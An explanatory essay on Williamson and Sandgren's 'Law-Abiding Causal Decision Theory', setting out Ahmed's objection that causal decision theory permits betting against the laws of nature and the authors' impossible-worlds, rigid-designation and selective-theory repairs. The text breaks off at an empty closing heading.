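# Williamson and Sandgren's "Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory"

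## Why causal decision theory seems to bet against the laws of nature

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, addresses a problem that the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed raised for causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Suppose you are almost certain that a particular system of deterministic laws holds, and someone asks you whether it does. Ahmed argued that CDT lets you answer no, however strong your evidence for yes. Williamson and Sandgren agree that CDT in its usual form has this consequence and that it is unacceptable. They blame the standard method for working out what would have happened had you acted otherwise, and they offer two repairs that leave the rest of CDT unchanged.

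*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2023 (volume 74, number 4, pages 899–920). The preprint, dated 5 January 2021, describes the paper as accepted and lists Williamson at the Australian National University and Sandgren at Umeå University in Sweden. Their 2020 companion paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, deals with a related problem, bets that the laws of nature make it impossible to win. According to Columbia University's page *Timothy Luke Williamson*, Williamson completed a doctorate at the Australian National University, then held a research fellowship at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute before becoming an assistant professor at Columbia. He is not the logician Timothy Williamson, who was Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford from 2000 to 2023, according to the University of Oxford's page *Timothy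 Williamson*.

### Newcomb's problem

CDT grew out of a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a reliable predictor guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that you would take that box alone.

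Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated using probabilities conditional on the act. Given that you take one box, you can be 99% confident that it contains the million, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, you can be 99% confident that the opaque box is empty, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing.

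A causal decision theorist replies that the million is already in the box or already absent, and nothing you do now will change that. Let p be your credence (your degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT favours taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes auspicious acts from efficacious ones. One-boxing is auspicious because it is a sign of riches, but it is not efficacious because it does nothing to bring them about. Critics of CDT commonly complain that one-boxers go home richer. Its defenders answer that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrational people, and that the rational act is still to take the extra thousand.

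Ahmed's objection applies the principle behind two-boxing to the laws of nature. The principle is that when you compare your options, you should treat whatever you cannot influence as settled, and if anything is beyond your influence, the laws of nature are. The objection does not depend on whether two-boxing is right.

### Dependency hypotheses and counterfactuals

David Lewis gave CDT an especially simple form in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He put the causal information into the states of the world, so that an act's expected value could be calculated with ordinary probabilities. For Lewis, a state is a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. Newcomb's problem has two of them. On the first, the opaque box contains $1,000,000, so taking only that box would get you $1,000,000 and taking both would get you $1,001,000.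 On the second, the opaque box is empty, so taking only that box would get you nothing and taking both would get you $1,000. You can't affect which hypothesis is true, but the true one determines what you would get from each act.

Write Cr(K) for your credence in the dependency hypothesis K, and u(o<sub>A,K</sub>) for the utility to you of the outcome of doing A when K is true. The expected utility of A is the sum over all the dependency hypotheses:

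U(A) = Σ<sub>K</sub> Cr(K) · u(o<sub>A,K</sub>)

CDT permits an act when no alternative has a higher U.

The formula is silent on what causal dependence is. One natural way to spell it out is with counterfactuals. A □→ B is the statement that if A were the case, B would be the case. Whether it rains does not depend on your taking an umbrella, because the rain would fall either way, while whether you get wet does depend on it. On this approach a dependency hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, and the formula becomes:

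U<sub>CF</sub>(A) = Σ<sub>K</sub> Cr(A □→ o<sub>A,K</sub>) · u(o<sub>A,K</sub>)

This is a mainstream version of the theory. Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea in a letter to Lewis in 1972, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978, and Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that the earliest formulations of CDT used counterfactuals and scarcely mentioned causation. Counterfactuals also arguably suit a decision maker better than causal talk does. In a draft titled *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines an assassin who knows that an equally skilled backup will fire if the assassin does not. The assassin's shot would cause the death, but the decision whether to shoot should rest on the fact that the victim dies either way.

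### The small miracle

To apply the second formula, you need to know which counterfactuals are true, and the standard account is again Lewis's. Roughly, A □→ B is true if, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in those most similar to the actual world. Which counterfactuals are true therefore depends largely on what counts as similar. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis decided this by working backwards from counterfactuals he took to be clearly true.

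Lewis's example is that Richard Nixon, in the last days of his presidency, did not press the nuclear button. We want it to be true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Lewis assumes for the sake of argument that the laws are deterministic, by which he means that any two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either at all times or at none. So no world in which Nixon presses the button can share both our laws and our past.

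One candidate for the nearest world keeps our laws intact. Given determinism, it must then differ from ours at every earlier time, and nobody knows enough about those differences to work out what would follow from them. A second candidate matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, contrary to our laws, and events after that follow the laws and lead to war. Lewis judges the second world nearer. He also considers a world in which a further miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets, but rejects it because the button would still bear fingerprints and the resemblance to our world would be merely approximate. His ranking puts avoiding large, widespread violations of law first, exact match of particular fact second, and avoiding small, local violations third. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

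Lewis calls the misfiring neurons a "tiny miracle", meaning that they violate *our* laws, in a world where those are not laws. No world violates its own laws, because a law is at least a regularity without exceptions. So if determinism is true, the actual laws would have been false had you done anything other than what you in fact do. Williamson and Sandgren call a truth modally fragile if it holds but would have failed had you acted otherwise. The fragility of the laws is harmless when the question is about Nixon and the button, but it matters when you bet money or your reputation on the laws themselves.

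### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed (2013) constructed such a case in *Causal Decision Theory* and returned to it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In Williamson and Sandgren's version, you are a scientist finishing a major paper on whether the universe obeys a certain deterministic system of laws, L. The theoretical arguments and the experiments both favour L, and your credence in L is just short of 1. In the paper's conclusion, you must either endorse L or deny it, and you care only about the truth. Endorsing L is worth 1 to you if L is true and 0 if it is false, while denying L is worth 0 if L is true and 1 if it is false.

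You should clearly endorse L, and Elga (2021) observes in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that this seems obvious before you have accepted any decision theory. To deny it, you would have to hold either that such a situation is impossible or that someone who reasonably thinks L more probable than not, and is sure that the answer has no influence on L, may still bet against L.

Ahmed's argument that CDT permits the denial has three premises:

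1. "I would win by endorsing L" entails "I would win by denying L".
2. If the first statement entails the second, your credence in the second is at least as high as your credence in the first.
3. If your credence in the second is at least as high, CDT permits you to deny L.

Premise 2 is a theorem of probability, since a statement can never be more probable than something it entails. Premise 3 comes from the counterfactual formula. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, the expected utility of each act is your credence that you would win by doing it. Premise 1 follows from Lewis's semantics, though it looks absurd because endorsing and denying L are contradictory answers to one question. Suppose you would win by endorsing L. Either you do endorse it or you do not.

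If you endorse L, the nearest world in which you do so is the actual one, and since you win there, L is actually true. L and the past together determine that you endorse L. The nearest worlds in which you deny L have the same past until just before the choice, so by the definition of determinism, L must be false in them. You would therefore have won by denying L.

*You deny L.* In the nearest worlds where you endorse L, L must be true, because otherwise you would lose there. Those worlds share our past until just before the choice. If L were true in our world too, determinism would make those worlds match ours at all times, so you would be endorsing L here. But you are denying L, so it is false in our world and you win.

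The entailment does not hold in the other direction. If L is false and would be false whichever answer you gave, you would win by denying it and lose by endorsing it. This asymmetry is why Williamson and Sandgren describe CDT in its usual form as biased against deterministic theories.

In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a colleague asking the denier for an explanation. The denier would have to reply, roughly, that they do believe L, but that it would have been false had they endorsed it, so they had no way of giving a true answer. No colleague would be satisfied with that. In a later post, *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz doubts that Ahmed's other deterministic case, Betting on the Past, does CDT much harm, and calls the denier's case "the real challenge".

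Ahmed has a second argument for the same conclusion, which does not depend on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. He holds that any theory worth calling causal must accept a principle he names Weak Causal Dominance. According to this principle, it is rational to do A if no world in which you do A is worse than a matching world in which you do B. Two worlds match if they agree on all particular facts causally independent of your choice. If a world in which you deny L and a world in which you endorse it have the same past, then by determinism L cannot be true in both. If L is false in the denial world, you win there, so the endorsement world cannot be better. If L is true in the denial world, you lose there, but L is then false in the endorsement world, so you lose there too. Denial is therefore never worse. Endorsement fails the same test, because when L is false in both worlds, you win by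 denying it and lose by endorsing it. Ahmed concludes that the objection applies to every existing formulation of CDT, and that the only way to avoid it is to modify the theory in a way that commits it to incompatibilism, the doctrine that free choice and determinism cannot coexist.

### One theory, two answers

The three premises show only that denying L is no worse than endorsing it. Denying L comes out better under a further assumption that Schwarz makes explicit: if L is false, it would still have been false had you chosen differently. He expects this assumption to hold in almost all situations where L is false.

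Suppose, for example, that your credence in L is 0.99, your credence that you will endorse it is 0.9, and the two are independent. Lewis's semantics and Schwarz's assumption together determine whether each act would win in each of the four possible situations.

| Actual situation | Credence | Would endorsing win? | Would denying win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You endorse L, and L is true | 0.891 | Yes | Yes |
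| You endorse L, and L is false | 0.009 | No | Yes |
| You deny L, and L is true | 0.099 | No | No |
| You deny L, and L is false | 0.001 | No | Yes |

Adding up the credences for each "yes" gives an expected utility of 0.891 for endorsing and 0.891 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.901 for denying. By the counterfactual formula, you should therefore deny a theory you are 99% sure is true, even though you could then be 99% sure that you had lost.

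The margin of 0.01 is your credence that L is false, and it does not depend on how likely you think you are to endorse L. If you were instead 90% confident of denying L, the values would be 0.099 and 0.109. Stronger evidence for L narrows the margin but never reverses it, and the two acts tie only if your credence in L is exactly 1. Without Schwarz's assumption, the margin may be smaller but cannot be negative.

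But there is a much simpler sum to do. Forget the semantics of counterfactuals and take the states to be the ones that any reader of the story would pick, "L is true" and "L is false". These are the column headings of Ahmed's own payoff table. Lewis's original formula then gives:

U(endorse L) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

U(deny L) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

That is the sensible verdict, and by an enormous margin. The two calculations agree about the situations in which L is false but differ about those in which L is true. If L is true and you endorse it, then according to common sense denying L would have lost, but on Lewis's semantics denying L would have won. If L is true and you deny it, then according to common sense endorsing L would have won, but on Lewis's semantics endorsing L would have lost.

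But U<sub>CF</sub> is the same theory as U, with "depend causally" written out in counterfactuals, and a single theory cannot require you both to endorse L and to deny it. The two sums must therefore use different dependency hypotheses. Williamson and Sandgren's defence of CDT begins from the claim that the simple pair, L and not-L, is the right one.

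## Two ways to hold the laws fixed: impossible worlds and the actual laws

Williamson and Sandgren call the pair "L is true" and "L is false" the L-partition. They give two reasons for treating its members as the dependency hypotheses in Betting on the Laws: everyone agrees that you cannot influence the laws, and whether L is true determines which answer wins.

A causal decision theorist who explains dependence in terms of counterfactuals cannot simply adopt this pair. For them, L has to amount to "I would win by endorsing L and lose by denying it", but it does not on Lewis's semantics, which makes the laws modally fragile. Williamson and Sandgren therefore need to make L modally robust, so that if it is true, it would still have been true whatever you did. They propose two repairs, one to the semantics of counterfactuals and one to the description of the bet. They offer both as a proof of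 concept and allow that there may be other ways to secure the L-partition.

### Impossible worlds

The new semantics comes from Daniel Nolan's *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*. Suppose determinism is true and you did not drop a cup. Then the past and the laws together guarantee that you did not drop it. To say what would have happened if you had, we must apparently change the past, change the laws, or give up the idea of your doing otherwise. Williamson and Sandgren call this Nolan's trilemma.

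Nolan finds all three options unattractive. Nobody who wants more petrol in the tank tries to get it by changing the laws of nature, and it sounds wrong to say that the laws would have been different if you had skipped lunch. We also rely on the actual past when we use counterfactuals. Someone who finds their umbrella in their bag may say, "If I had left it in the bar, that would have been the third I'd lost this month." For that to be true, the two earlier losses must also have happened in the imagined situation. As for giving up on doing otherwise, educated people who accepted Newton's deterministic physics went on using counterfactuals without any trouble.

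Nolan responds by allowing the imagined situation to be impossible. An impossible world is a way things could not be, and one can model it as a set of propositions that leaves out some of what its members entail. Such a set can contain the actual past, the actual laws and your dropping the cup, without containing the proposition that you did not drop it. There were already reasons to want such worlds. "If 27 × 4 were 131, then 131 would be composite" seems true, while "If 27 × 4 were 131, it would be 1310" seems false. Possible worlds cannot explain the difference, because 27 × 4 is not 131 in any of them. Nolan adds that when we imagine a cup falling, we pay little attention to how the fall came about. We combine the familiar laws, the familiar past and the dropped cup, even though they may be inconsistent, and work out what happens next.

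The proposal works only if an impossible world can be closer to ours than every possible world in which you drop the cup. That contradicts the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, a plausible principle on which every possible world is closer to any given possible world than any impossible world is. Nolan's counterexample is a game with a boy called Oliver, in which the players arrange balls in a square grid, tip them into a bag and count them as they come out. One count gives 63. Nolan tells Oliver that they must have miscounted, because if there had really been 63 balls, 63 would have been a square number. That seems true, even though the bag could have held 63 balls and 63 could not have been square.

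Nolan admits that such cases are unusual. Under determinism, however, the new semantics needs an impossible world for almost every false antecedent. Suppose a strong man stands still with a hammer beside a glass vase. The most similar world in which he swings the hammer does not seem to be one whose past and laws dictate that he stands still. Nolan replies that we should compare worlds in the respects we care about when we use these counterfactuals, including both the past and the laws, rather than by overall similarity.

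Williamson and Sandgren keep Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, but they let the closest worlds be impossible and give priority to matching our past and laws. They add a condition called Localised Impossibility, under which, other things being equal, a world is further from ours the more impossible facts or events it contains. For example, a world just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much nearer than the very remote world in which every proposition is true.

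Without Localised Impossibility, Ahmed's problem would return. Suppose L is true and you endorse it. In one impossible world, you both endorse L and don't endorse it. That world matches ours in an extra respect, since you endorse L there, and you win by doing so. If it were the closest world in which you don't endorse L, you would have done no worse by not endorsing L. Localised Impossibility makes it more distant than a world in which you simply don't endorse L, because the contradictory act is a further impossibility.

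If L is true, it is now true in the closest worlds where you endorse it and in the closest worlds where you deny it. If it is false, it is false in both. So:

(you endorse L □→ you win) if and only if L is true

(you deny L □→ you win) if and only if L is false

The members of the L-partition are therefore lists of counterfactuals. With a credence of 0.99 in L, the counterfactual formula now gives 0.99 for endorsing and 0.01 for denying, the same as the simple sum. Ahmed's other argument also fails. Weak Causal Dominance permits denial only if no world in which you deny L is worse than a matching world in which you endorse it. Once impossible worlds count, some worlds in which you endorse L and win are matched by worlds with the same past and laws in which you deny L and lose.

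Schwarz had considered repairs of this kind in *Decision-making under determinism*, but he worried that they lead to contradictory outcomes, which it is unclear how to value. If the laws and the past entail that you lower your arm, and both would still hold if you raised it, then contradictory things would be true if you raised it. Williamson and Sandgren answer that an impossible world gets its utility from the outcomes that hold in it. They accept that two claims can each be true of what would have happened without their conjunction being true of it.

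This is enough for Betting on the Laws. You care only about answering truly, and in the closest world where you deny a true L, you answer falsely. The past and laws of that world entail that you give a true answer, but Localised Impossibility rules out your giving that answer as well. An agent who cares about many things would need to know much more about what such a world contains. Williamson and Sandgren do not defend a precise similarity ranking, and Nolan leaves open which conjunctions of earlier and later facts hold in the closest worlds.

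### Changing the past instead

It would be simpler to keep the laws, stay with possible worlds and let the past vary. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr defend this view of counterfactuals. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Dorr argues that if you had blinked once more than you did, history would have been very slightly different all the way back. We can still rely on the past in everyday reasoning, because the facts we rely on, such as how many umbrellas someone has lost, are too coarse for such tiny differences to change them.

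Lewis had doubted that two deterministic worlds anything like ours could stay only slightly different for long, since small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. Write Φ(x, p) for the state that the laws produce x units of time after the initial state p, and let d measure how dissimilar two states are. For any finite period t and any margin ε, however small, every initial state p′ close enough to p satisfies

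d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t.

A law-abiding world can therefore resemble ours as closely as you like for any length of time. Williamson and Sandgren also report Dorr's argument that we lose less by giving up the past than by giving up the laws, since people spend their lives trying to discover the laws but few do so to learn the exact arrangement of atoms long ago.

On this view CDT tells you to endorse L, and Dorr counts that in its favour. Williamson and Sandgren respond with a parallel case, Betting on History. You are about to publish a paper on H, the claim that the universe was once in a particular state. Your credence in H is just short of 1, you are convinced that determinism is true, and you must either endorse H or deny it. Suppose H is true and you endorse it. On the Goodman-Dorr view, if you had denied H, the past would have been slightly different, so H would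 have been false and your denial correct. Ahmed's proof therefore works with H in place of L, and CDT again permits you to bet against something you are almost sure of. Schwarz had described a bet of the same form in 2014.

It does not help that the differences are tiny, since H is so specific that even a tiny difference makes it false. Another defence, which Gallow finds in Dorr, is that such decisions are too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them. But Newcomb's problem is outlandish too, as Williamson and Sandgren point out, and causal decision theorists have always taken it seriously.

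Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adds another counterexample, Law-Bet2. Let P be the proposition that the laws, combined with the actual state of the universe at noon yesterday, guarantee that you will not raise your arm. Raising it wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. You are certain of determinism, so you know P is true exactly when you keep your arm down. Keeping it down is therefore sure to win $1, and raising it is sure to lose $1. But if the laws would have been the same whichever you did, P would also have had the same truth value, so CDT values raising your arm at $9 more than keeping it down.

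Law-Bet2 is a problem for the Goodman-Dorr view, but it is no reason to prefer the impossible-worlds view. That view also holds the laws fixed, so on its own it leads to the same bad advice. Williamson and Sandgren need their companion theory for bets like this one. Betting on History is the case where the two views differ.

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, published after Williamson and Sandgren's paper, holds both the past and the laws fixed by giving up a rule of inference. The rule is that if Q and R would each have been true, and together they necessitate S, then S would have been true. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, which are systems of equations that describe how some variables influence others. To find out what would have happened had you chosen differently, you set the variable for your choice to a new value and recalculate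 whatever it influences. One correct model contains your choice and whether any law is violated, and another contains your choice and the initial conditions of the universe. Your choice influences neither, so both would have stayed the same. No correct model contains all three variables, because the variables in a model must be able to vary independently, and under deterministic laws the initial conditions and the absence of any violation fix your choice.

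Gallow's theory gives the right answer when you bet on the laws alone or on the initial conditions alone, but no answer when you bet on their conjunction. Gallow doubts that this is a defect, because a conjunction can be under your control when neither part of it is. Suppose you could flip a coin but don't. You can't make it land heads or make it land tails, but by flipping it you can make it false that it lands neither. Schwarz objects in a 2023 post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, asking how rationality could require you to accept a bet on each part but require nothing about a single bet on both. Impossible worlds have an advantage here, since a single world contains both our past and our laws. But to settle the combined bet, that world must also contain their conjunction, which Williamson and Sandgren do not guarantee.

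### Betting on the actual laws

In their other repair, Williamson and Sandgren keep Lewis's semantics and look more closely at what the scientist is betting on. When physicists disagree about the laws, they disagree about the laws of this world, not about which laws hold in nearby worlds where people act differently.

The word "actually" can make this explicit. If you say that with lower taxes people would save more than they actually do, you are describing another world, but "actually" still refers to this one. An expression that keeps the same reference across worlds is a rigid designator. Let L@ be the proposition that this world, rigidly designated, is one where L holds. Suppose L is true and you endorse L@. If you had denied L@, there would have been a small miracle and L would have been false, but L@ would still have been true because it is about this world, so you would have lost.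 You would win by endorsing L@ if and only if it is true, and by denying it if and only if it is false. This restores the L-partition without impossible worlds.

For most bets, the change makes no difference. Whether it rains does not depend on how you bet, so it doesn't matter whether you bet on rain or on rain in the actual world. The change matters only for bets on unusual subjects, such as the laws.

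The repair has problems of its own. L@ is about one particular world, so if it is true, it is true whichever world we consider. Some accounts of probability give such propositions a probability of 1 or 0, but the scientist's credence in L@ is supposed to be something like 0.99. Williamson and Sandgren accept that their repair needs an account of credence that allows this. The repair also has a strange consequence: if you had denied L@, L would have been false, and you would seem to be right in saying that L does not actually hold. Yet you would lose a bet on L@, because L@ is about our world, not the one where you denied it. Williamson and Sandgren grant that this is odd but think it harmless, since you are placing your bet in our world.

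### Betting on Laws*

Kment raised the obvious reply that someone can offer you a bet on plain L and insist that it is not about L@. Williamson and Sandgren call this case Betting on Laws*. They respond that it is not a genuine decision because it violates act-state independence, the requirement that the true dependency hypothesis would still hold whichever act you performed. Their slogan is "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". Versions of CDT seldom state this requirement, since ordinary cases satisfy it automatically.

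On Lewis's semantics, the candidate dependency hypotheses for a bet on plain L are the four combinations below. The credences come from the earlier example, where you are 0.99 confident in L and 0.9 confident that you endorse it.

| Hypothesis | Would endorsing L win? | Would denying L win? | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | 0.891 |
| C2 | No | Yes | 0.010 |
| C3 | Yes | No | 0 |
| C4 | No | No | 0.099 |

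Suppose C1 and L are both true. Then you must be endorsing L, because denying a true L loses, and neither answer loses if C1 is true. In the closest worlds where you deny L, L is false. It may also be false there that you would have won by endorsing L, because the laws of those worlds may allow you to endorse L while it remains false. If so, C2 holds in those worlds instead of C1. So C1 might not have been true if you had answered differently, which means the four hypotheses fail the test.

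Elga notes that this argument covers only a limited range of partitions. It assumes that each act has a definite outcome under each hypothesis, and it relies on Lewis's miracles. Williamson and Sandgren themselves raise the more awkward possibility that Ahmed could make the hypotheses rigid, so that C1 becomes the claim that both counterfactuals are true in the actual world. The rigid hypotheses pass the test and bring back the advice to deny L. Williamson and Sandgren reply that "dependency hypothesis" is a technical term, so they may stipulate that the counterfactuals in it are not rigid. They also ask why Ahmed should insist on rigidity here while refusing it for L, but they face the same question, since they insist on it for L and refuse it here. Part of their case for the stipulation is that CDT goes wrong in Betting on Laws* without it, which will not persuade anyone who thinks CDT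 does go wrong there.

If Betting on Laws* is not a decision, CDT does not apply to it. Most people would still say that you should endorse L. Williamson and Sandgren offer an error theory for this judgment, on which you ought to endorse L@ and we rarely distinguish L@ from L. A bet on L itself, they say, is something like a bet on what the laws would have been if you had acted differently, and it is not clear that a rational person should be able to bet on that.

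This is the least convincing part of the repair. You know without doing any physics that L and L@ are either both true or both false in our world, so bets on them would pay out in the same circumstances. That explains why people confuse them, but it also makes it hard to believe that betting on one is sensible while betting on the other is not a decision at all.

### Choosing between the repairs

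The impossible-worlds repair avoids this difficulty. If the closest worlds always share our laws, L and L@ have the same truth value in them, so Betting on the Laws and Betting on Laws* are both genuine decisions with the same answer. Someone who dislikes impossible worlds can keep L@ and accept that the theory gives no answer in Betting on Laws*. Williamson and Sandgren find both repairs plausible and do not choose between them.

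Williamson and Sandgren also think other versions of CDT can use the L-partition. In Brian Skyrms's version, a dependency hypothesis gives the chance of each outcome conditional on each act. One could require that the chance of winning given that you endorse L is 1 if L is true, and that the chance of winning given that you deny L is 1 if L is false. If the past and the laws rule out an act, its chance is 0 and the usual ratio definition leaves chances conditional on it undefined, so Williamson and Sandgren would take conditional chances as basic. Schwarz tried a similar idea in 2014 and found a problem. Skyrms analyses chances in terms of credences over possible worlds, and any possible world that combines our laws with a different act has a different past, so the conflict between the laws and the past returns. For causal models, Williamson and Sandgren suggest building in the assumption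 that your choice does not affect L. They leave the details of both extensions to others.

Elga says that both repairs "give up fairly fundamental framework assumptions" and that their appeal depends on whether someone can build new foundations for them. In Elga's own framework, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and supposing that you perform an act means spreading your probability over possible worlds in which you perform it. The framework therefore has no worlds in which you do what their past and laws rule out. It also doesn't allow a credence of 0.99 in L@, because L@ is true in all possible worlds or in none.

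## Bets that the laws forbid you to win: selective causal decision theory

Elga doubts the foundations of the two repairs, but accepting the repairs also creates a problem. Once the laws are modally robust, CDT has to cover some further cases, and its recommendations there are bad.

### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's example, you choose between two bets, A1 and A2, on P. P is the proposition that the actual universe was in a certain state H at some past time and that its laws are L. You know that if P is true, the past and the laws determine that you will take A2, and that if P is false, they determine that you will take A1.

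| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| A2 | Win $2 | Lose $10 |

These payoffs follow Williamson and Sandgren's description of the case. In their table, A1 wins $1 when P is false, but the verdict is the same with either set of payoffs.

You cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same credence in P, call it p, to assess both bets:

U(A1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

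U(A2) = 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

A1's expected value is higher than A2's by 9 − p, which is at least 8 whatever p is, so under CDT you should always take A1. But A1 wins only if P is true, and if P is true, you could take A1 only by breaking the laws. So everyone who takes A1 loses $1, while everyone who takes A2 wins $2.

A2 wins only $1 in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, where Ahmed shows that the choice has the same payoffs as a bet on whether the actual laws will hold for the next five minutes. In the worlds that CDT considers, A1 loses $1 if the laws hold and wins $10 if they fail, while A2 wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they fail. You are certain that they will hold. Ahmed adds that a bookie could offer the bets repeatedly and be sure of winning a dollar each time from anyone who chose A1.

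A causal decision theorist might have replied that Betting on the Past, like Betting on Laws*, violates act-state independence and so is not a genuine decision. The repairs rule out this reply, because under either one P would have had the same truth value whichever bet you took.

Williamson and Sandgren accept that the case is a counterexample to standard CDT and add two more. In one, you face Betting on the Laws, but a physicist friend has discovered that L, if true, determines that you will not endorse it. This changes neither your credence in L nor what you care about, so under CDT you should still endorse L.

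The other, Betting on Betting, arises for the rigid-designation repair. Let B@ be the proposition that you actually take the bet you are offered. The bet costs you $10 if B@ is true and pays $100 if B@ is false. If you decline, you neither gain nor lose money. If your credence in B@ is b, CDT values betting at 100 − 110b, which is positive when b is below about 0.91. So CDT tells you to take the bet unless you are already fairly sure that you will take it.

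### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson had already proposed selective causal decision theory (SDT) as a remedy in their 2020 companion paper. They introduce it with the example of Simone, a convinced determinist who can bet on a proposition H about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Her credence in H is 0.99, so the bet's expected value under CDT is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But Simone also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet, so if she does bet, she can only lose $10.

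Simone may be right that she would win a car if she were to bet. Sandgren and Williamson argue that this counterfactual is true but irrelevant to her decision, because she knows that betting and winning would take a violation of the actual laws. Betting in the hope of the car would be wishful thinking. SDT removes such counterfactuals in three steps:

1. For each act A, find the dependency hypotheses under which doing A is not worth taking seriously. It is enough that you know that doing A under that hypothesis would violate the actual laws.
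2. Let D<sub>A</sub> be the proposition that one of those hypotheses is true. When you assess A, replace your credence in each hypothesis with your credence in it given that D<sub>A</sub> is false.
3. Calculate expected utility with the adjusted credences, and choose an act that scores highest. An act is ruled out if no hypothesis is left for it.

The quantity to maximise is:

U<sub>R</sub>(A) = Σ<sub>K</sub> Cr(K | ¬D<sub>A</sub>) · u(o<sub>A,K</sub>)

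CDT can exclude an outcome only if you have no credence in its dependency hypothesis, and that excludes a whole column of the payoff table, whereas SDT can exclude a single cell. When no outcomes are excluded, U<sub>R</sub> equals U and the two theories agree. A general belief in determinism excludes nothing, because you can hold it without knowing which of the outcomes in the table would break the laws.

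In Betting on the Past, taking A1 when P is true would violate the laws, and so would taking A2 when P is false, which leaves one possible outcome for each bet. U<sub>R</sub>(A1) is −1 and U<sub>R</sub>(A2) is 2, so under SDT you should take A2. Simone's bet scores −10, compared with 0 for refusing.

Given the physicist's discovery, you should deny L under SDT. Suppose your credence in L is 0.99. You set aside the outcome in which you endorse a true L, so endorsing scores 0 and denying scores 0.01. As with the advice that made Ahmed's original case an objection to CDT, you are denying something you are almost sure is true. But here you can't win by endorsing L, because you won't endorse it if it is true and would be wrong to endorse it if it is false. In the original case, you don't know what L determines, so under SDT you set nothing aside and, with either repair in place, should endorse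 L.

SDT also handles Betting on Betting if you may set aside the outcome in which you bet and B@ is false. Betting then scores −10. Williamson and Sandgren justify setting it aside by saying that you would be doing something you are certain you are determined not to do. But B@ is only the claim that you bet, not a claim about the past or the laws, and the outcome is impossible because you can't both bet and not bet in the actual world. They do allow that there may be grounds other than law-violation for setting outcomes aside, such as an oracle telling you that you will not survive tomorrow's battle. But what the oracle reports is supposed to be out of your hands, whereas whether you take a bet seems to be up to you.

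Renormalising the credences matters more when you are unsure whether determinism is true. Sandgren and Williamson give a case with three hypotheses: P determines that you take A2, Q determines that you take A1, and R determines neither. A1 pays 10, 1 and 10 under P, Q and R, and A2 pays 2, −10 and −10. CDT recommends A1 whatever your credences, because A1 pays more under every hypothesis. If your credences are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, SDT values A1 at about 1.2 and A2 at about 1.8, so it recommends A2. If they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, it values A1 at 7 and A2 at −6, so it recommends A1. The more likely it is that your choice is open, the more weight SDT gives to A1's advantage under R.

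### Is it still a causal theory?

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed had already argued that a causal decision theorist cannot ignore two of the four outcomes in Betting on the Past without abandoning the theory. He says that CDT must give weight to all four because its evaluations depend on what would happen if you acted otherwise, even in worlds that are certainly not actual.

Sandgren and Williamson reply that a theory is causal because of how it calculates expected utility, and that you may first use other kinds of reasoning to decide which outcomes to include. They also deny that SDT is EDT in disguise. Taking A1 is conclusive evidence against P, so an evidentialist would leave out the outcome in which you take A1 and P is true. SDT leaves it out because you believe, whichever bet you take, that the laws do not allow that combination.

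In Betting on the Past, this is only a difference in explanation, since EDT also values the bets at −1 and 2. In Newcomb's problem, it changes the advice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, you are unlikely to take both boxes and find the million, but you don't know of any law against it. All four outcomes therefore stay in the calculation, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

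In 2015 Ahmed tried to show that theories like SDT lead to one-boxing anyway. He treats facing a predictor with 99% accuracy as a lottery, with a 99% chance of facing a predictor who is certainly right and a 1% chance of facing one who is certainly wrong. If you set aside the outcomes that each predictor rules out, you get EDT's recommendation. Sandgren and Williamson answer that "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" are not dependency hypotheses, because whether the predictor is right depends on what you do, unlike the contents of the box. If the million is in the box, the predictor will be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both.

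### Are these decisions at all?

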